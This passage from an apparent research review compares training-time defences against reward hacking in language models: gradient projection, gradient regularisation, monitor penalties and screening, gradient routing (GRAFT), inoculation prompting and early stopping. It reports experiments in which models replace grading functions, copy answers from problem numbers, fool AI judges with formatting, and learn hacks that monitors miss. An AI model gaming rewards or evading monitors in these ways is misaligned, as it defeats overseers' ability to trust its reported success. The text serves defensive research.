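where the bars denote Adam's running averages. The sizes of the entries of $u$ cancel, and only their signs remain. If the trusted direction is (0.96, 0.28), Adam moves the layer's output weights along (1, 1), and about 23% of the step's squared length falls outside the trusted direction. For a long direction with normally distributed entries, the figure is about 36%. Training would still be confined to one output direction per matrix, but not to the one that the clean data supplied. Success under those conditions would make it even more important to test a random direction.

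A run with a lower learning rate would test the slowness explanation directly. This test is needed because the learning rate alone can determine whether a hack grows. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment with Adam, a wrong answer that was accepted for only one prompt shrank in all ten runs at each of the three lowest learning rates and grew in all ten at each of the two highest. Wang and colleagues found that making the planted hint harder to use also delayed hacking, but the model eventually reached nearly full reward in every case.

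The trusted subspace may also fail to exclude the hack because the method restricts the directions a layer can write along but not the inputs it can respond to (NSPO does the opposite). For one token, the projected gradient is $U\Lambda U^\top\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ is the error signal and $x$ is the input, which the projection leaves unchanged. If clean training taught a layer to write along some direction when the model has worked out an answer, reinforcement learning could teach it to write along the same direction when the model gets the answer from the problem number. Copying and solving end in the same correct number, so they probably share many output directions. This may be why the runs with larger subspaces resisted the hack for less time.

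The method also needs clean examples of the task. A developer who has them could train on them directly, or give plain reinforcement learning the same supervised warm-up, but the baselines include neither. The method's main attraction is that clean examples might be easier to obtain than a list of loopholes. Deng and colleagues mention positive early results from updating the trusted directions during training, but give no figures. Updating them from the model's own recent changes could add directions that support the hack to the trusted set.

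### Penalising steep gradients

Gradient regularisation limits the length of the gradient instead of its direction. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to an answer has a large effect on its score. Their method maximises

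$$J(w) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_w J(w)\|^2$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the method computes a second gradient at slightly shifted weights. This raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one experiment, which hardly matters when generating the answers takes more than seven seconds.

Projection worked well against reward hacking when the judge was weak. Qwen2.5 models were trained on school mathematics, with another language model as the judge scoring their answers. Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and the gradient norm rose as the hacking began. The table shows true accuracy after training.

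| Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

In Deng and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, gradient regularisation only delayed the collapse. The value of $\gamma$ may have been poorly chosen, but the loophole was also different. Copying a number that is always correct is a reliable strategy, whereas fooling a judge with odd formatting may depend on details that are easy to disturb. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour wrong solutions on flat peaks.

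A model with a single weight shows how this can happen. Let $p$ be the probability of a hack that always earns 1, with every other answer earning 0, and let the weight be the log-odds of $p$. The average reward is $p$ and its slope is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p$ = 0.5 and vanishes as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The penalty therefore resists the change from rarely hacking to often hacking, but not the final state in which the model always hacks. With a penalty strength of $\gamma$ = 4, the hack grows at about a quarter of the speed it would have without the penalty when $p$ is 0.2. Once $p$ passes 0.5, the penalty speeds it up. In this example, $\gamma$ above about 5.2 would stop the hack from getting started, but it would also stop a legitimate skill that began from the same low probability and earned the same reward.

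### From gradients back to rewards

Some later work uses similar ideas without projecting the gradient. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) finds a direction in a model's activations that is associated with hacking, scores each sampled answer along it, and uses the scores to change the GRPO advantages. A hack and an honest success that earn the same reward then get different advantages. The method keeps whatever their gradients share, so it avoids the main drawback of projecting out the hacking part, but it depends on the direction identifying individual hacks correctly.

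Three of Deng's co-authors have since worked on the reward itself. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied models trained with one reward for correct answers and another for something easier, such as brevity. When training added the two rewards, models often stopped solving problems and collected only the easy reward. Reducing the weight of the easy reward delayed this collapse but did not prevent it. Their remedy is to give the easy reward only when the answer is also correct. With a brevity reward, Qwen3-4B then solved 58% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22% when training added the rewards.

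That remedy removes the reward for the hack, which projection leaves in place. The remedy would not have helped with the disguised problem number, however, because copying the number earns the reward for correctness.

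## How does projection compare with other training-time defences?

A developer who can recognise at least some hacks during training has alternatives to projection. They can penalise those hacks, leave them out of the update, or let the model learn from them only in weights that the developer later deletes. The last method, gradient routing, is closely related to projection.

### Penalties and screening

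*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares several defences on a shared benchmark. Its coding environment, from 2025, is the full version of the one used in the search for a reward-hacking direction, where Qwen3-4B could replace the function that graded its programs. The prompt mentions the function's name but not the loophole. Before training, the model tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of answers. Under plain GRPO, the model found the loophole within about 100 steps in every run, and the trained model hacked 79% of the time.

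The first tests compared two ways of using a monitor, a program or model that flags suspected hacks. A penalty subtracts reward from a flagged answer, whereas screening leaves the answer out of the training update. With a perfect monitor, the penalty cut hacking to about zero and screening to 0.9%. The models trained with either method also solved more problems honestly than a model trained without the loophole.

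Even with perfect screening, hacking rose slowly during training. The model kept writing correct programs that also replaced the grading function. Screening let these through because they did not count as hacks, and training on them probably made the replacement more common. A penalty lowers the hack's probability, which seems to have limited these replacements too. A projection that only prevents movement towards the hack would not lower that probability.

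With an imperfect monitor, the size of the penalty matters. In this environment an answer earned 0.5 for correct formatting and another 3 for passing the tests, and the penalty was 3. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, the average hack earns

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest failure gets a reward of 0.5, so training still favours hacking over failing. Hacking rose sharply in one run for this reason. If the monitor catches a share $p$ of hacks, the penalty has to exceed $3/p$ for hacking to get less reward on average than failing honestly. But a larger penalty also lowers the reward for honest work more when the monitor flags it by mistake.

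Screening was more fragile than the penalty. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. A language model acting as judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught roughly 85–95% of hacks. Penalties based on its judgments still gave some protection, though they greatly reduced the trained model's ability to solve tasks without hacking. Screening with the same judge failed in two of three runs.

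In the runs that ended in hacking, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. The model may have learned to hack in ways the monitors missed, but there were too few runs to be sure.

### How GRAFT works

GRAFT, a form of gradient routing, is designed for monitors that miss some unwanted behaviour. Gradient routing dates from 2024. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used it to remove dangerous capabilities from language models when some of the harmful training data is mislabelled. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to reinforcement learning.

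GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two adapters of equal size, each consisting of extra neurons in every layer. The retain adapter is meant to learn the task, and the forget adapter is meant to learn the hacks. Both are active while the model writes its answers, and the monitor's flags don't affect the reward. Unflagged answers update both adapters. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, at double strength. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

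Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated the two behaviours less well than extra neurons did. Two LoRA adapters add their changes to the same weight matrix, so the model's output depends only on the sum of those changes. The researchers suspect that training on unflagged answers therefore pushes both adapters in similar directions.

GRAFT also changes how GRPO computes the advantage. Suppose a group of eight answers contains four flagged hacks and one honest success, each with a reward of 1, and three failures with a reward of 0. The group's mean is 5/8. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the honest success has an advantage of 3/8 and each failure has −5/8. Only these four answers update the retain adapter, and their advantages add up to −1.5. Ward and colleagues found that this kind of imbalance made the retain adapter unstable. GRAFT therefore leaves flagged answers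 out of the mean, which falls to 1/4. The honest success then has an advantage of 3/4 and each failure has −1/4, so the four advantages add up to zero.

A model trained with both adapters active might not work well when one is removed. GRAFT therefore also trains the model in an anchor environment, a separate set of problems with no loophole. This training uses and updates only the retain adapter.

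### Masking as a projection

The update, apart from the anchor problems, can be written as

$$
\begin{pmatrix} g_R \\ g_F \end{pmatrix}
= \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unflagged}} \begin{pmatrix} g_{i,R} \\ g_{i,F} \end{pmatrix}
+ 2\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{flagged}} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ g_{i,F} \end{pmatrix}
$$

where $g_{i,R}$ and $g_{i,F}$ are the parts of answer $i$'s gradient that belong to the retain and forget adapters. Replacing $g_{i,R}$ with zero is a gradient projection. The protected subspace contains every direction that changes a retain weight, and the projection keeps only the part of the gradient that lies outside it.

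Most of the methods in earlier sections apply one projection to a whole batch, which also removes any part of the gradient from honest answers that lies along the blocked direction. GRAFT projects the gradient of each flagged answer separately, so an honest answer keeps its full gradient unless the monitor flags it by mistake. With GRAFT, the developer also doesn't have to find where the hack lies in the weights, because they decide before training where the model may store it.

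This choice of subspace also stops Adam's rescaling from adding a component along the blocked directions to the update, because each blocked direction is a single weight and rescaling zero still gives zero.

Adam can still undo routing's change to each adapter's overall gradient size. Suppose a retain weight and a forget weight each receive a gradient of 1 from unflagged answers and 3 from flagged ones at every step. Routing changes the totals to 1 for the retain weight and 7 for the forget weight. Ordinary Adam divides each total by its usual size, so both weights move equally fast. GRAFT instead divides both by 4, the size they would have had without routing, so the retain weight moves 0.25 units and the forget weight 1.75. *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* uses essentially the same correction for ordinary projection.

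The example also shows why GRAFT doubles the flagged gradients. Without routing, each weight would move 1 unit, for a total of 2. With routing, doubling keeps the total at 2, so the model as a whole learns the hack about as fast as before. If the model learned flagged hacks more slowly, the monitor would in effect be changing the reward, and training would favour the hacks the monitor missed.

### What happened on Qwen3-8B

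Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on arithmetic puzzles in which the model had to reach a target number using a given list of numbers. The model returned a short program with its answer, along with a test for that answer, and earned full reward if the answer passed. This allowed three kinds of hack, of which the monitor could detect only one. A short stage of supervised training beforehand had given the model a hacking rate of 4.7%.

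| Training | Answers that were hacks |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Reward penalty | about 26% |
| Both adapters, no routing, one deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT, before deletion | up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 1.6% |

With no defence, the model hacked in most of its answers. The penalty eliminated the kind of hack that the monitor recognised, but the model learned another kind instead. A developer relying on that monitor would have seen no hacks and might have released the model. With GRAFT, the kinds of hack that the monitor missed stayed at or below their starting rates.

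The version without routing is the most informative control. It has the same two adapters and deletes the same one, but every answer updates both. Deleting half of the trained weights can reduce hacking by itself, as it may have done in the Qwen3-4B experiment with reversed directions. Here, routing reduced hacking by 20 points more than deletion alone. Both versions used the same learning rate, so slower training cannot explain the difference.

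Ward and colleagues report that GRAFT still improved task performance, by roughly 16 percentage points over the starting model on puzzles where cheating was impossible. The scores in their appendix imply a slightly larger gain, from 60.2% to 79.2%. Training only on the anchor problems, which also involved Python, improved performance only slightly, so most of the gain must have come from training on the puzzles.

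They also trained Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at longer coding tasks. Half of the attempts were hacks, and only a fifth of the hacks were labelled. When a prompt told the model to cheat, the model trained with GRAFT never did. A model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated about 30% of the time, and the version without routing cheated 80% of the time. Without that prompt, GRAFT had no clear advantage over most of the other methods. These results come from one run per method and 99 test tasks.

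### Does routing relieve the pressure to hack?

Projection leaves the training pressure to hack in place. Routing may reduce that pressure on the rest of the model, because the model can earn the reward by learning the hack in removable weights.

Suppose two weights, $a$ and $b$, produce an amount of hacking equal to $a + b$, and the reward for hacking stops growing when this total reaches 1. If a developer finds only $a$ and blocks it, $b$ will climb to 1. Suppose instead that $a$ is in the forget adapter, $b$ is in the retain adapter, and flagged answers supply 80% of the push towards hacking. For every 0.2 units that $b$ moves, $a$ moves 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.8 units. The total reaches 1 when $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.1, so deleting $a$ removes nine-tenths of the hack. If the monitor flagged nothing, both weights would reach 0.5, and deleting $a$ would remove only half.

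Ward and colleagues suggest three ways GRAFT might limit what the retain adapter learns from undetected hacks. One is that a model already earning full reward from a detected hack gains little by finding another. This fits the puzzle experiment, where the model never adopted the undetected hacks. It cannot explain the Qwen3-32B results, because the training examples there were fixed.

Another explanation is that the forget adapter also makes undetected hacks more likely, which shrinks the updates they cause. If a single weight sets the log-odds of a hack with probability $p$, the slope of the hack's log-probability with respect to that weight is $1-p$. The slope is 0.99 when the hack has a probability of 1%, but only 0.1 when the forget adapter has raised the probability to 90%. Preventative steering relies on a similar effect, but uses a fixed direction instead of an adapter.

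Finally, an undetected hack may strengthen features that already exist in the forget adapter instead of creating new ones in the retain adapter. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for this weak. Routing worked on these tasks, but their experiments don't establish how much of its success came from relieving the pressure to hack.

### What GRAFT needs and where it fails

GRAFT depends on a monitor that detects some hacks, and on those hacks resembling the ones the monitor misses. Ward and colleagues also trained a model of 135 million weights in six toy environments. GRAFT suppressed the undetected hacks in all six, and often helped a good deal even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the hacks it could detect. But in an addition task, the final model hacked about 60% of the time after the researchers swapped which hacks the monitor could detect.

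The anchor environment was unnecessary in the puzzle experiment, where hacking was 0.4% without it. In the toy environments, leaving it out reduced task performance to nearly zero in two cases and to below the starting model's level in a third. A developer may struggle to find problems with no loophole to use as an anchor, but a version of the target environment with a reward penalty also worked.

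Like projection, routing can remove useful learning, because honest answers update both adapters and deleting one can remove part of the skill. When Ward and colleagues ran the trained 8-billion-weight model on coding tests with changed prompts, deletion lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points in four of the five versions, although the full model hacked hardly more than the original there.

Routing also requires the developer to run a model that hacks, which could cause harm if the model can act outside a sandbox. If the model hacks every time, it produces no honest successes to learn from. This happened in one version of a toy sorting task, where a reward penalty did slightly better than routing.

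The comparison is biased against penalties because Ward and colleagues chose environments in which a penalty leads to undetected hacking. They did not measure how common such environments are. Their monitors were also simple rules, whereas a company would probably use a language model. In their own summary of the work, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence as limited to small models and simple monitors.

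### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting needs no monitor during training. The developer adds an instruction that presents the hack as acceptable or even desired, then removes it when training ends. The developer hopes the model will learn to hack only when told to.

Results with inoculation vary widely. In the 2025 benchmark, some runs on Qwen3-4B showed little hacking once the instruction was removed, while in others the model had learned the hack almost completely. The instruction that protected best against hacking also reduced coding performance the most. In the arithmetic puzzles, inoculation reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with GRAFT. Ward and colleagues did not tune the learning rate separately for inoculation, so a better setting might have narrowed the gap.

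When only half of the puzzle prompts allowed hacking, inoculation matched GRAFT on both hacking and task performance. The model could learn the honest task from the other half even if it hacked whenever it could, and all the methods reached similar task performance. GRAFT's lead over inoculation may therefore depend on the share of prompts that allow hacking.

### Stopping before misalignment appears

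A developer can sometimes avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training sooner. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their runs. Three others became misaligned in one run, making seven misaligned runs in all.

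Researchers saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one whose alignment score did not differ significantly from that of its secure counterpart. On average, these copies had already learned 93% of the insecure-code task, with at least 90% in five of the seven runs and 75% and 87% in the other two.

Early stopping worked less well when the training data was closer to the unwanted behaviour. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, and stopping early never prevented this while keeping 90% of what the model had learned of the task. Even with insecure code, truthfulness sometimes declined as soon as the model began to learn. In one run, the last checkpoint that was still truthful had learned 5.9% of the task, and in another it had learned none.

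The 93% figure also somewhat overstates how well early stopping works, because Schreiber and Goldstein chose the stopping point after seeing the whole run. An intermediate copy could also pass their test despite a shift too small to be statistically significant. For GPT-4o, where they could not save intermediate copies, they cut the learning rate to 3% of its default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. They acknowledge that concept ablation fine-tuning achieved a better trade-off on the two models its developers tested, but it takes more work for each new model.

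Early stopping is a strong baseline for reward hacking too. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, stopping plain training at its peak would have given almost the same true reward as two epochs with projection. But the developer would have needed a measure of true reward to find that peak, while with projection it mattered much less when training stopped. Gradient routing was first tested in reinforcement learning on a toy gridworld, where a simple method with early stopping later did about as well.

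### What each method must know beforehand

These defences ask for different kinds of information, which often decides which of them a developer can use.

| Method | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Projection that protects good behaviour | Examples of that behaviour |
| Projection that blocks bad behaviour | A direction, from examples or an unprotected trial run |
| Trusted-direction projection | Clean examples of the task |
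| Gradient routing | Labels for some hacks, and usually problems without loopholes |
| Penalty or screening | Labels for most hacks, including each main kind |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the hack, or of hacking in general |
| Preventative steering | A direction for the unwanted trait |
| KL penalty | A reference model and a choice of prompts |
| Early stopping | Saved copies and a test for the unwanted behaviour |

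If a developer can label hacks accurately, projection has little advantage over a penalty, which is simpler and also makes the hack less likely. If the labels cover only some kinds of hack, routing has the best evidence so far. Projection is more attractive when the developer has clean data but no labels, as trusted-direction projection assumes.

A KL penalty on alignment data beat projection in one of Azarbal and colleagues' two experiments. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies a KL penalty to the model's predictions of the words in the prompt, but not to its answers. This kept hacking below 3% across three tasks, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training. This method needs a reference model but no examples of hacks. Ackermann and colleagues' gradient regularisation also needs no information about the hack, but it does need a well-chosen penalty strength.

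Some monitors may also need less information than the table suggests. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) built a monitor from the activations of an early copy of a coding model, without using any model-written hacks. The monitor detected hacking in a later copy, and using it to guide training reduced hacking and increased honest successes.

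No published study appears to have compared projection and gradient routing directly. Ward and colleagues did not include projection in their baselines, and Deng and colleagues did not include routing. The hacking rates from the two studies are not comparable because they used different models, loopholes and training lengths. Both methods could be tested on the same tasks, since Wong and colleagues' coding environment is public and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* adds medical chat and biography writing.

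Such a test should also use more than one family of models. The main experiments on projection, routing and penalties in reinforcement learning all used Qwen. EleutherAI, a research group, built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole and found that Qwen 3 models learned to hack them very slowly unless told to look for hacks. After fine-tuning on half of the loopholes, Qwen3-32B exploited fewer than 5% of the others without being asked, while OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25%. Even if a defence contains hacking in Qwen, hacking may be harder to contain in a model that generalises it as readily as GPT-OSS 20B.
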